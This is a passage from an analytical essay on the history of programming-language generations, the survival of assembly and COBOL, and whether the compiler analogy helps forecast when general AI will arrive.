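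Part of Martin's promise came true in another way. In 1960, a company buying a $2 million computer could justify paying $250,000 for a custom payroll program. A company buying a $50,000 machine in the 1980s could not, so it bought a standard package and changed its payroll procedure to fit. Spreadsheets also let people do many jobs that had once needed a COBOL program. Brooks knew of many users who could not write a program but were good at solving new problems with these tools. These users got applications without programming, though programmers had written the packages and the spreadsheet software.

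### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Backus wrote in 1981 that the next revolution in programming would need a far more powerful kind of language and a way to run its programs at not much greater cost. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project that attempted both. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo called ICOT, led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, and Japan's large computer makers lent it researchers. By 1992 the project had cost more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million at that year's exchange rate.

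The planners took the number five from the history of hardware. Their first four generations were computers built from valves, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense integrated circuits, and the fifth would be computers that could reason. Clarke describes the plan as merging hardware and software generations, in that the programming language would reflect the steps of machine reasoning and the hardware would reflect the language.

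ICOT based this plan on logic programming, the approach behind Prolog, in which a program consists of facts and rules. It wanted machines that could make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, where one inference is a single application of a rule. It also planned software to run on these machines that would use large stores of expert knowledge and understand and translate ordinary language.

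Logic programming seemed well suited to parallel hardware, in which many processors work at once. For example, a program might have a rule that a traveller can get from Nara to Sendai through any town with a train from Nara and a train to Sendai. Prolog tries one town at a time, and if it finds no onward train, it goes back and tries the next. A computer with 500 processors could in principle check 500 towns at the same time.

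In practice, such a computer has to keep track of a huge number of half-finished attempts, so ICOT's researchers chose a simpler kind of logic programming. When several rules might apply, the program makes a quick test, commits to one rule and drops the others. In the train example, it would settle on a town and could not go back if there was no onward train. Programmers who wanted the program to search the alternatives had to write the search themselves, whereas Prolog does this automatically.

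The project came closest to its aims in hardware. ICOT's largest machine had 512 processors, and the project reported that its machines reached the lower end of the target speed. Its researchers also wrote an operating system and experimental programs that compared proteins, reasoned about legal cases and proved theorems. But they did not produce a computer that could converse or translate reliably, and the machines did not become successful products. Clarke had already judged in 1991 that the Japanese, American and European fifth-generation projects had generally fallen well short of expectations.

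In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. A follow-up project then made ICOT's language available on ordinary computers by translating its programs into C, a third-generation language.

One explanation for the disappointment is that ordinary processors improved too quickly. If they double in speed every two years, a specialized machine that starts out ten times faster loses its lead in under seven years. ICOT needed years to design each machine, and buyers could get a cheaper workstation that also ran all their other software.

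Some logic programmers blamed the language instead. ICOT had given up automatic search, which made its programs easier to run in parallel but less suited to the reasoning they were supposed to do. Its researchers had to rebuild by hand some of what had made logic programming attractive.

Others thought the project had misjudged what intelligence requires. Brooks cites the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum, who held that expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human experts) gain their power from richer knowledge, not cleverer inference. If so, faster inference could not solve the main problem, because someone still had to find the experts and write down what they knew. This explanation seems the strongest, because ordinary computers have since reached the lower end of ICOT's speed target and logic programming still has not become dominant.

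Fuchi and other defenders replied that critics were judging the project by promises outsiders had made. They said its real purpose was research into parallel computers and logic programming, and that it had built the machines and trained many young researchers. Outsiders did raise expectations, and Clarke names Feigenbaum and his co-author Pamela McCorduck as lobbyists for an American equivalent. But the original plan also included translation and language understanding, so the defence works better for the hardware than for the project as a whole.

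Fortran's customers had already ordered the 704 for other reasons, and they could try the compiler without giving up assembly language. Users would have needed a new computer, a new language and a new way of thinking about programs, all at once, to adopt the Fifth Generation as ICOT first planned it.

### Dates and labels

The time between an early working example and wide use differed greatly from one generation to another:

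| Generation | Early working example | Wide use | Time between | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly language (second) | 1949, on the EDSAC computer in Cambridge | By 1954 | About 5 years | Later than "third-generation" |
| High-level languages (third) | By 1954, Laning and Zierler's compiler | 1958 in science, after about 1970 in business | About 4 years in science, at least 16 in business | In use by 1982 |
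| Fourth-generation languages | Early 1960s, programs that generated sorting routines and reports | By about 1990, for part of business software | Nearly 30 years | Early 1980s |
| Fifth-generation languages | 1972, Prolog | Not reached | No date | Early 1980s |

The date for business programming comes from Clarke, who ties it to compilers for the 1968 COBOL standard. The intervals also depend on what counts as the first example. High-level languages took 13 years to reach scientific programmers, counting from Zuse's 1945 design. Fourth-generation languages took about 15 years, counting from the commercial products of the mid-1970s.

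The generations also did not appear in numerical order. Zuse designed his high-level language before anyone had written an assembler, and Prolog (fifth generation) is two years older than the first version of SQL (fourth generation).

The generation numbers came later and helped to sell products. Backus's team called its work "automatic programming" and did not think of it as a third generation. Martin's *Application development without programmers* (1982) helped to popularise the term "fourth generation" when companies already had such products to sell. By 1986 the US National Bureau of Standards was also using the term, in Fisher's *A Functional Model for Fourth Generation Languages*. The term "fifth generation" referred to computers that nobody had built yet.

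Clarke expected at least one more generation, the sixth, based on neural networks. He wrote that its developer "merely pours experience into the machine". Developers would no longer have to describe a problem or even understand the field it came from.

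## Why replaced programming languages are still in use

High-level languages took over most programming decades ago, yet every computer still runs machine code, and people still write assembly language and COBOL. An old technology can survive because the new one depends on it, because it is still better at certain jobs, because replacing it costs more than keeping it, or because people need it when the new one fails. These reasons differ in how long they last and how many people they keep employed.

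### Machine code under every program

Compilers freed people from writing machine code by hand, but computers still need it. Pplware's *Quais são as linguagens de programação mais usadas em 2026?* (2026) reports that 62% of the 14,099 developers who answered a question in Stack Overflow's yearly survey had used JavaScript in the past year, and 58% had used Python. All their programs were either turned into machine code or ran inside another program that had been compiled to it. The blog post *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* adds that such languages rely on the compiler's optimiser, the part that makes programs faster, to remove the layers that make them convenient to write.

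Computers therefore run far more machine code than they did before Fortran, though almost nobody earns a living by writing it.

### Hand-written assembly in video decoding

A frame of high-definition video has about two million pixels, and a decoder repeats the same few calculations on large blocks of them. Modern processors have vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Compilers can turn an ordinary loop into vector instructions, but programmers often write better vector code by hand in assembly language.

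*Autovectorization measurements from dav1d and ffmpeg*, a post on the forum of the LLVM compiler project, compares the two on a rented eight-core server. The test program was dav1d, a widely used video decoder, and the test video was a long clip from Netflix. The post gives these speeds for two compilers, GCC and Clang, in frames per second:

| Version of the decoder | GCC | Clang |
|---|---|---|
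| With hand-written assembly | 450–460 | 450–460 |
| Compiled, with automatic vectorisation | 185 | 177 |
| Compiled, without it | 128 | 118 |

Hand-written assembly made the whole decoder about 2.5 times as fast as the best compiled code, and 3.5 to nearly 4 times as fast as code compiled without automatic vectorisation. Part of the gap arises because the C code given to the compilers is usually too general to allow the optimisations used in the assembly version.

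Larger claims usually concern a single function or a weaker baseline. Tom's Hardware's *'The biggest speedup I've seen so far'* reports a 100-fold speedup from assembly in FFmpeg, a popular video program. FFmpeg's developers soon explained that the figure applied to one function in "an obscure filter". A reader of their mailing list found that the programmer had discovered an error in the code, and that a corrected version was 55 times faster. The baseline was C code compiled without automatic vectorisation, which handled one byte at a time, while the assembly handled up to 64.

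By 2021, dav1d contained about 140,000 lines of assembly, according to the release notes *dav1d 0.9.1*. About 90,000 were for the processors in most PCs and 50,000 for the ARM processors used in phones, since assembly for one doesn't run on the other. So much work can be worthwhile in a decoder because the same few routines run for hours on a huge number of devices. But better algorithms can matter more than better coding. An earlier post, *A few reminders about dav1d*, describes one that made decoding about 10% faster, a bigger gain than much of the assembly had brought.

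Elsewhere, programmers mostly leave slow code alone even when they could write faster code than the compiler does. *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don’t. Why?* gives the example of a program that adds up five million numbers scattered across a table of ten million places. The compiler has to fetch the numbers in the order the program specifies, because changing the order of additions can slightly change the result. A programmer who knows that the empty places contain zeros can instead add up the whole table from start to finish, and hand-written assembly that did this was about 14 times faster.

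The post argues that people rarely improve compiled code with hand-written assembly because mixing the two is so awkward. Several readers disagreed. One said that mixing them is easy enough when there is a good reason, and another said that most programs spend their time waiting for a database or a file. A third pointed out that the programmer could write the faster loop in C, which the author accepted. All these explanations imply that compilers could take over most programming without beating the best assembly programmers, as long as their output was fast enough that improving it was seldom worth the trouble.

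### COBOL in governments and banks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked 24 agencies which three of their computer systems most needed modernising. From the 69 systems they named, GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the 11 in the worst state. Eight of them use outdated languages. The two Treasury systems are 59 and 51 years old and run on COBOL and assembly language. Old languages counted against a system in the ranking, so the list doesn't show how common COBOL is across the government.

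Other systems often depend on software written in an older language. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes the GAO's description of a Treasury system that holds taxpayer data and is written in assembly language and COBOL. Many IRS processes use its output, directly or indirectly. A replacement has to reproduce everything those processes rely on, including any rules that exist only in the old code.

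Replacement projects can also fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to replace its health records system since 2001 and abandoned its first three attempts. It began a fourth in 2017 and installed the new system at five medical centres. It paused the work in April 2023 because doctors and patients were dissatisfied, and later resumed it.

An agency might put off replacing an old system because, by a rough calculation, the savings could take many years to cover the cost. The ten systems that the GAO singled out in 2019 cost about $337 million a year to run, or $34 million each on average, according to the GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). If replacing one cost $300 million and halved its running costs, the agency would need almost 18 years to recover the money. If one attempt in three failed after the agency had spent the full amount,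 each success would cost $450 million on average, and recovering the money would take more than 26 years.

Delaying modernisation also causes problems that tend to get worse. Fewer people know the old languages each year, so agencies may have to pay more to hire those who do, and seven of the 11 systems have known security weaknesses. Yet by February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems from 2019. According to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026 would make agencies list all their old systems and draw up five-year plans for them. CGI is a consultancy, so it may profit from such plans.

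Banks face the same choice, and it is harder for them because customers expect their accounts to work every day. Figures on how much COBOL banks use are less reliable than the GAO's, because many come from companies that sell COBOL tools or replacements. In 2022 one such company, Micro Focus, published an estimate of about 800 billion lines of COBOL in use worldwide, when the usual figure had been 220 billion. Programmers can't have written the difference in a few years, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong. US government agencies planned to spend $83 billion, or 79% of their computing budgets, on running existing systems in 2025, but the GAO doesn't know how much of that goes to old ones.

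### Reading assembly when the compiler does badly

Compilers sometimes make a program worse, and somebody then has to read the instructions the compiler produced to find out why. In the tests on dav1d, Clang's automatic vectorisation made 1,548 of 2,214 functions at least 10% faster, but it slowed down 218 of them, about one in ten, by 5% or more. GCC's slowed down 249. FFmpeg's developers switch off GCC's automatic vectorisation because it caused problems.

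*Why performance optimization is hard work* describes another weakness. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler must choose which values to keep in them. If a rarely used part of a loop needs many registers, GCC may move other values out to memory on every pass, even if the rare part never runs. The first Fortran compiler simulated each program partly to avoid this kind of waste.

A programmer can often fix such a fault by rewriting a few lines of C, without writing any assembly, but she still has to be able to read assembly. She also has to read it when a program crashes and leaves only a copy of the computer's memory. A company may need this skill badly for one week and then not again for a year, so a few specialists can serve many programmers.

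### How quickly an old technology should disappear

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula for how a new technology replaces an old one. Let *f* be the share of the work that the new technology does. The model assumes that the relative growth of *f* is proportional to the share the old technology still has:

d*f*/d*t* = *b* *f* (1 − *f*),

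which has the solution

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *b*(*t* − *t*₀).

Here *t*₀ is the midpoint, when each technology does half of the work, and *b* determines the speed of replacement. The new technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when little of the old one is left. Fisher and Pry found that the formula closely fitted data on many kinds of replacement.

Suppose a new kind of programming language goes from 10% to 90% of the work in ten years. Five years after the midpoint, its share *f* is 90% and *f*/(1 − *f*) is 9, so 5*b* = ln 9 and *b* is about 0.44. The ratio grows ninefold every five years. Ten years after the midpoint it is 81, which leaves the old language with 1/82 of the work, or about 1.2%. Fifteen years after the midpoint it is 729, and the old language has 1/730, or about 0.14%.

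Assembly language has lasted much better than this. If high-level languages passed the midpoint in 1970, assembly's share of the work should have fallen to about one part in 31 billion by 2025. Even if high-level languages had taken thirty years to go from 10% to 90% of the work, assembly's share should have been only 0.03%. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 6.9% of respondents wanted to work in assembly over the next year, compared with 1.4% for COBOL and 1.3% for Fortran.

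These percentages don't measure how much work is done in each language. Respondents could name several languages, wanting to use a language is different from using it, and some of those interested in assembly were still learning to program. But if only one in a hundred of the people who wanted to write assembly spent their working time on it, they would still make up 0.07% of developers, twice what the slower version of the model allows. The TIOBE index ranked assembly 18th in April 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the index measures interest on search engines, not lines of code, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Programmiersprachen* (2026).

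The model fits Objective-C better. It was once the main language for iPhone apps, but it had no strong niche after Apple introduced a successor. An earlier edition of a yearly survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, found that Objective-C had lost two-thirds of its users in six years and that fewer than 2% of programmers still used it. A fall from 6% to 2% in six years gives *b* ≈ 0.19. At that rate, a replacement takes about 23 years to go from 10% to 90%.

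*「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), from the Japanese news site @IT, reports that the November 2026 edition put Objective-C, Ruby and Scala at 2–3% each. Objective-C may therefore have stopped declining, but surveys aren't accurate enough to confirm this. The research firm SlashData put Ruby at 10% in 2025 and found that its use had doubled in two years, while JetBrains found that Ruby had lost more than half its share since 2017.

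A lasting niche needs a change to the formula. If the old technology will always keep a share *c* of the work, the model can apply only to the rest, and the old technology's total share becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(*b*(*t* − *t*₀))).

With a floor of 2% and the same speed as before, the shares are:

| Years after the midpoint | Old technology, no floor | Old technology, 2% floor |
|---|---|---|
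| 0 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 0.14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.015% | 2.0% |

The two columns are almost the same until the replacement is nearly over, so early data can't show whether there will be a floor or how high it will be. Predicting a floor requires looking for jobs that the old technology does better.

Video decoding provides such a floor as long as people can beat compilers at it. Old government systems instead make the decline very slow. If agencies keep modernising them at the rate of three in ten every five years and eight months, half will be left after 11 years and 1% after about 73. In the example without a floor, what remains of the old technology eventually halves every 19 months. The government rate is based on only ten systems, too few to be reliable, but the difference between the two rates is large.

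Machine code doesn't fit the model, because compilers produce it instead of competing with it. In *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, Robinson argues more generally that models based only on competition are misleading, partly because the ways technologies support one another are probably just as important.

### What happened to the programmers

In *On (not) replacing humans*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, SLi (2025) asks whether compilers replaced programmers or reduced their number. The number of people who program has grown enormously. About 60 computing centres had Fortran in late 1958, and even if each had employed 100 programmers, that would have been 6,000 people. SlashData estimates that 27 million people, or 56% of developers, were using JavaScript in 2025, which implies about 48 million developers in all.

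This growth also depended on cheaper computers. Fortran made each job so much cheaper that customers had to want 1.6 to 2.3 times as many programs for total spending on programming to stay the same. Demand grew by much more than that, largely because computers became cheap enough to put in every office and eventually every pocket. If computers had stayed as expensive as they were in 1958, compilers might have reduced the number of programmers.

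Fortran also reduced coding and debugging to between 20% and 43% of the cost of solving a problem, with most of the cost now in working out what the program should do. In the discussion under *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?*, the author argues that this shift is why assembly programmers generally didn't become unemployed. They already had side skills, such as judging how a program should arrange its data and turning a vague description into a precise design, and these became the main thing employers paid for.

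The argument is plausible, though its author offers no employment records. Official US projections show a similar division today. BGR's *These Are The Programming Languages Developers Want To Learn The Most* cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of software developers, testers and quality analysts will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. The Bureau separately counts "computer programmers", who mostly write code to other people's designs, and projected that their number would fall by 10% between 2023 and 2033.

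Growth in an occupation doesn't show that the people already in it did well. Fortran let scientists write their own programs, so many of the new programmers had never written assembly. Employment totals don't show how many of the assembly programmers moved into the new work and how many left.

The survival of a technology shows even less about what happened to the people who depended on it. If an old technology keeps 2% of the work and the total amount stays the same, about 98 of every 100 people who used it have to do something else. If the total grows fiftyfold, the remaining 2% can employ as many people as before. Assembly programmers were lucky that demand for software grew very fast and that the new jobs used much of what they already knew.

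## What the programming-language analogy says about the distance to general AI

Most people who compare language models with compilers are predicting that programmers will stop reading source code, as most stopped reading assembly. Few use the comparison to judge how near general AI is, and the same history can support a near date, a distant date or no date at all.

### Who makes the comparison

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the computer security company Trail of Bits, rejects an argument that several people made at a conference of AI engineers in New York in late 2025. They predicted that developers would soon never need to look at code. They recalled that some programmers had resisted languages like C because these gave them less control than assembly, and thought the same thing was happening with language models.

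In *Prediction*, the blogger tjltjl describes what might replace source code. A person would write an explanation about as detailed as a college textbook exercise and add a couple of difficult test cases, and a model would then write the program. The model could write many different programs from the same description, but if the description were precise enough, the vast majority would be correct. People would still look at the source code occasionally, as they do with assembly.

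Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, expects language models to change software development about as much as the first high-level languages did. thenote.app's *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* reproduces his view that later languages made programmers more productive but changed the nature of their work much less.

Karpathy uses his own numbering, in which Software 1.0 is code that people write. In Software 2.0, people supply examples and a training procedure finds the numbers in a neural network that do the job. In Software 3.0, people write instructions in English and a language model carries them out. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, treats Software 3.0 as an era already under way. According to *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a summary of one of his talks, Karpathy also imagines a "neural computer" with no operating system or applications,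 which would take in raw video or sound and draw whatever screen the user needs at that moment.

These claims are all about how people will make software, and they could all come true even if agents still couldn't run a sales department. SLi points out that predictions about AI replacing programmers usually depend on unstated assumptions about what models will be able to do, and those assumptions can't come from a comparison with compilers.

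Karpathy applies the comparison to general AI itself. He told Patel in 2025 that he saw AI as an extension of computing and couldn't say where AI began. He placed compilers, code editors and search engines on the same continuum, along which people gradually hand over more of the low-level work. Patel asked whether a million copies of a true AGI would cause an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said one had been going on for decades and counted compilers as an early part of it. Patel disagreed, arguing that compilers had made programmers more productive without causing an explosion, whereas AGI would replace the programmer.

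### Three readings of the same history

Someone who expects general AI soon could argue that it is another step like earlier advances in programming languages. Sceptics doubted that a compiler could match a good programmer, but Fortran won over scientific programmers within about a year. On this view, instructing an agent in English would be the next step, and general AI would follow when agents could carry out nearly any instruction.

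Someone who expects general AI much later could point to past promises that programmers would no longer be needed. The Last One and the fourth-generation languages automated the routine part of the work and left the rest to people, and Japan's Fifth Generation project never produced a computer that could converse reliably. On this reading, general AI is a new name for a final step that earlier projects failed to achieve.

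The history also suggests a third reading, that both sides are asking the wrong question. New languages were added to the old ones, so general AI might arrive as another layer on top of existing software, with no particular day when it takes over. Karpathy's remarks come closest to this reading. None of the people above uses programming languages to argue for either of the other two readings.

The near reading needs a generation to have a typical length, and it doesn't have one. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts as the early working example of the next generation, the earlier intervals give these dates:

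| Precedent | From early example to wide use | The same wait from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level languages in science | About 4 years | 2026 |
| Assembly language | About 5 years | 2027 |
| High-level languages in business | At least 16 years | 2038 or later |
| Fourth-generation languages, for part of business software | Nearly 30 years | About 2052 |
| Fifth-generation languages | Not reached | No date |

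Almost anyone in the debate could find a date they agree with using this analogy. They can also choose where to start counting and how many steps to count. For example, a future historian might count chatbots, agents and systems that learn continually as three generations or as one.

Reading the analogy as evidence that general AI is far off has a different weakness. The Fifth Generation project's failure shows that its method didn't work with the machines and knowledge of its time. Today's models converse and translate well, which the project's machines could not do, so its failure is weak evidence of how much is still missing. It is better evidence about the reliability of forecasters, who have wrongly announced before that the last step was near.

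As for the third reading, the survival of old languages is compatible with any arrival date for general AI, since banks could still be running COBOL when it arrives. Karpathy's stronger claim, that there will be no sudden jump in what AI can do, needs evidence about AI itself.

### Less effort or new abilities

All general-purpose programming languages can express the same computations, given enough memory and time. Machine code can do anything a Python program can, since every Python program ends up running as machine code. A Python program can also simulate a processor one instruction at a time, and so run any machine-code program for that processor.

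Fortran therefore reduced the work people had to do to get a calculation from the IBM 704, but didn't enable the machine to calculate anything new. General AI, by contrast, would have to do tasks that current systems can't do however carefully people instruct them. A long record of programming getting easier is weak evidence about how soon new abilities will appear.

The best reply is that the effort a task takes determines whether it gets done. Suppose a program would take 40 person-years to write in assembly language, and a laboratory can spare only 15. If a compiler cuts the work to a quarter, the program takes ten person-years and the laboratory can write it. Without the compiler, writing the program would have been impossible for that laboratory. Some early Fortran users said much the same about their own projects.

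The reply is right about Fortran, but it applies only when somebody knows what to write. In 1957 nobody could have written a program that reliably told cats from dogs in photographs, in Fortran or any other language, because nobody knew a method. General AI is in a similar position. If an ordinary computer can run it at all, someone could in principle write a suitable program in machine code today, but nobody knows which program to write. Easier programming helps with that only indirectly, by letting researchers try more ideas.

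Training a neural network is a way to find programs that nobody knows how to write. This makes Karpathy's Software 2.0 a bigger break with the past than the step from one software version to the next. Researchers got computers to handle English by training networks on a huge number of examples. They never managed to write exact rules for turning every English sentence into logic. Someone who had watched programming languages grow more abstract might have expected the trend to end in a compiler for English that used such rules.

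Current AI systems depend on high-level languages because people write the training software in them, but the systems themselves aren't the next item in the series from Fortran to SQL to Prolog. How fast that series advanced doesn't indicate how fast training will produce further abilities.

### Translating instructions and completing them

A compiler starts from a complete description of what a program should do and must preserve its meaning. A language model usually starts from an incomplete description and has to fill it in. *Code Semantic Zooming* (Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su, 2025) gives the example of asking for the number game 2048 "with AI support", which could mean an AI that plays the game by itself or one that only gives hints to a human player. A model picks one meaning and writes the program, whereas a compiler would reject the request.

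Critics of the comparison also often point out that a model may give a different answer each time. Fowler, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, said that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs. With a language model, he can't save his instructions and count on getting the same program later. Haldar, who calls language models compilers, replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that the comparison is about a step up in abstraction, and that engineers have always built things from unreliable parts.

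Haldar has a point, because repeatability is the smaller difference. A developer could make a model assign the same meaning to "AI support" every time, and that meaning could still be wrong. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article on Fowler's site, makes this distinction by calling models "inferrers" of what people want. It adds that restricting a model enough to make it predictable might remove what makes it useful.

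Compilers also became reliable gradually. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* describes early compilers that had bugs and quirks that varied by manufacturer. Programmers settled doubtful cases by reading the assembly. Language standards later specified what a program should do on any machine. A standard can do this for Fortran because the meaning of every valid statement can be written down, but no standard could determine what every customer means by "AI support".

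Even source code can leave some of a program's behavior undefined. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number, and all three wrote the obvious translation. On most computers, the largest ordinary integer in C is 2,147,483,647. C doesn't define what happens if a program adds one to it, while Python gives 2,147,483,648. Trail of Bits concludes that the models changed the function's meaning.

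This example is weaker than it looks, because the two functions agree on every input for which C defines a result. The translation would be wrong only if the original programmer had relied on what a particular compiler did with the largest number. But a translator can't tell from the function alone whether the programmer did so, and this supports the broader argument about missing context.

Trail of Bits has a better example from its own work. Its plagiarism detector, Vendetect, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, which can be risky in Python, and rewrote the function. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the program no longer produced any results. The original function had been safe. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name.

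### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

In the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in everyday language. Its supporters thought the machine would take over work from the programmer. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra answered that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because the programmer and the machine also have to communicate, and a bad way of communicating can give both of them more work.

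He thought formal symbols helped because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are easy to say in English. His evidence came from mathematics, which he believed had stagnated whenever people did it mainly in words. For example, the problem "a square and ten of its roots make thirty-nine" can be written as *x*² + 10*x* = 39. A schoolchild can then add 25 to both sides, get (*x* + 5)² = 64, and find that *x* = 3. In words, the same steps are much harder to follow, and mistakes are harder to notice.

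Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in everyday language would be as difficult to build as to use. They were difficult to build, but for many ordinary jobs they are easier to use than he expected. He didn't allow for machines that could fill in missing details sensibly, or for how often people would accept any of several reasonable results. Someone who asks for a chart of monthly sales, for example, may be happy with any clear chart.

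His point about extra work has held up better. Ba and colleagues had 26 graduate students work on two programming tasks, using either Claude Code, a coding agent, or a method in which students read and edited pseudocode, an outline of the program with explicit conditions and loops. Sixteen of the students also answered questions about the programs they had just made, and got 56% right after using the pseudocode but only 9% after using the agent alone. The group was small, and Ba and colleagues were testing their own method and added the questions partway through the study. Even so, the large gap suggests that people can get a program by asking in English without learning much about what it does.

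### A language model in place of a compiler

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) also tested language models as compilers in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*. They gave the models C code for 20 calculations, such as multiplying matrices and rotating an image, and asked for assembly language. They then ran the results and compared them with the output of ordinary compilers. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 27.85% of attempts for the x86 processors used in most PCs, 32.30% for RISC-V and 35.02% for ARM.

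Most of the errors were easy to detect. Across four models, Zhang and colleagues counted about 16,000 errors that stopped a program from being built, such as using instructions that don't exist, and 622 cases where a program ran but gave a wrong result. Larger models did better, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the older GPT-4o by five percentage points.

All of these models date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to what Astra could do. But a model would have to be extremely reliable to replace a compiler. The video decoder dav1d, for example, has more than 2,000 functions. If a model translated each function correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 14% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of getting 2,000 of them all right. An agent of late 2026 can run an ordinary compiler, so it has no reason to do the compiler's work itself.

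For general AI, the more important ability is filling in details missing from instructions, which a compiler doesn't need to do. Much office work begins with incomplete instructions, and an employee who asked about every missing detail would be of little use. When models fill in these details well, they make some of the decisions that earlier languages left to people. This is the best argument for treating current systems as more than another generation of languages. But it doesn't show when general AI will arrive, because we can't infer from the history of compilers how quickly models will learn what the developer of Vendetect knew about his own program.

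### Brooks's aeroplane and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the history of flight, rather than programming languages, to argue directly about how far away general AI is. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the arrival of an engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. He expects AI to transform the world as aeroplanes did, with people involved in its use for decades, as pilots still are in most aircraft.

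In this analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon. Better aeroplanes will never get there, because the journey needs rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks says researchers also don't know how much gravity their rocket will have to overcome.

The mathematics of rockets shows why this matters. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *v*, and the rocket has to change its own speed by Δ*v*, its weight at launch divided by its weight when the fuel is gone is

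e^(Δ*v*/*v*).

Reaching orbit from Earth takes a Δ*v* of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, and a good chemical rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4, so the ratio of its fuelled mass to its empty mass must be about 10. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the required Δ*v* roughly doubles and the ratio rises to about 110. At four times the diameter, the ratio is about 12,000. Brooks thinks chemical rockets probably couldn't carry people into orbit from the smaller of these two planets, and might never be enough on the larger. If general AI is like this, people who underestimate its difficulty only modestly could mistake a hopeless project for a hard one.

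In surveys, Brooks usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person predicts. He writes that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works", so the analogy explains his view clearly but adds no evidence for it. Someone who thinks general AI is within reach of ordinary progress could compare it to Australia, which early aeroplanes couldn't reach but later ones could.

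A reader of his post raised another objection. Unlike the empty space between Earth and the Moon, the space between current AI and human-level AI is full of useful systems, each of which could teach researchers something about how minds work. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the substances found in living things, but chemists learned to make more and more of them.

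The history of flight is also less discouraging than Brooks suggests. Only 66 years passed between the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 and the first Moon landing. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky also published the rocket equation in 1903, so people were already working on rockets when the aeroplane was new. Brooks could answer that this history doesn't help if the gravity is much stronger, and nobody knows whether it is.

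### Can analogies improve a forecast?

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether people predict better when they use analogies systematically. They suspected that people normally look for one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. Their procedure has five steps:

1. An organiser describes the situation and lists possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts, preferably at least five.
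3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The organiser derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

Green and Armstrong tested forecasts on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from the structured procedure were right 46%.

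Experts who thought of two or more analogies made correct forecasts 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. Among those with two or more, those who also had direct experience of the closest case were right 60% of the time, though this figure is based on only 23 forecasts. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with others improved accuracy. In the 22 cases where experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

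The results support the use of several analogies, but they don't prove that the procedure caused all of the improvement. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and people who could recall several similar cases may have understood the conflicts better to begin with. The study also covered only eight conflicts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes related research in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right less often than their low-confidence ones (28% versus 41%).

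For general AI, the question might be what current systems and their direct successors will do within ten years. They could take over nearly all intellectual work, take over part of it, or stall until someone finds a new approach. The ratings in this example are rough judgements:

| Analogy | Main similarity | Main difference | Rating | Outcome it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran | A working product won over sceptics | It translated complete instructions | 4 | Nearly all |
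| Fourth-generation languages | People state the result they want | They handled only a few kinds of task | 6 | Part |
| Electrification of factories | A technology with many uses | Motors can't help to reorganise a factory | 5 | Part |
| Fifth Generation project | It aimed at reasoning and language | Its machines had few customers | 4 | Stall |
| Flight and the Moon | Rapid progress with one approach | Nobody knows that the goal needs another | 3 | Stall |

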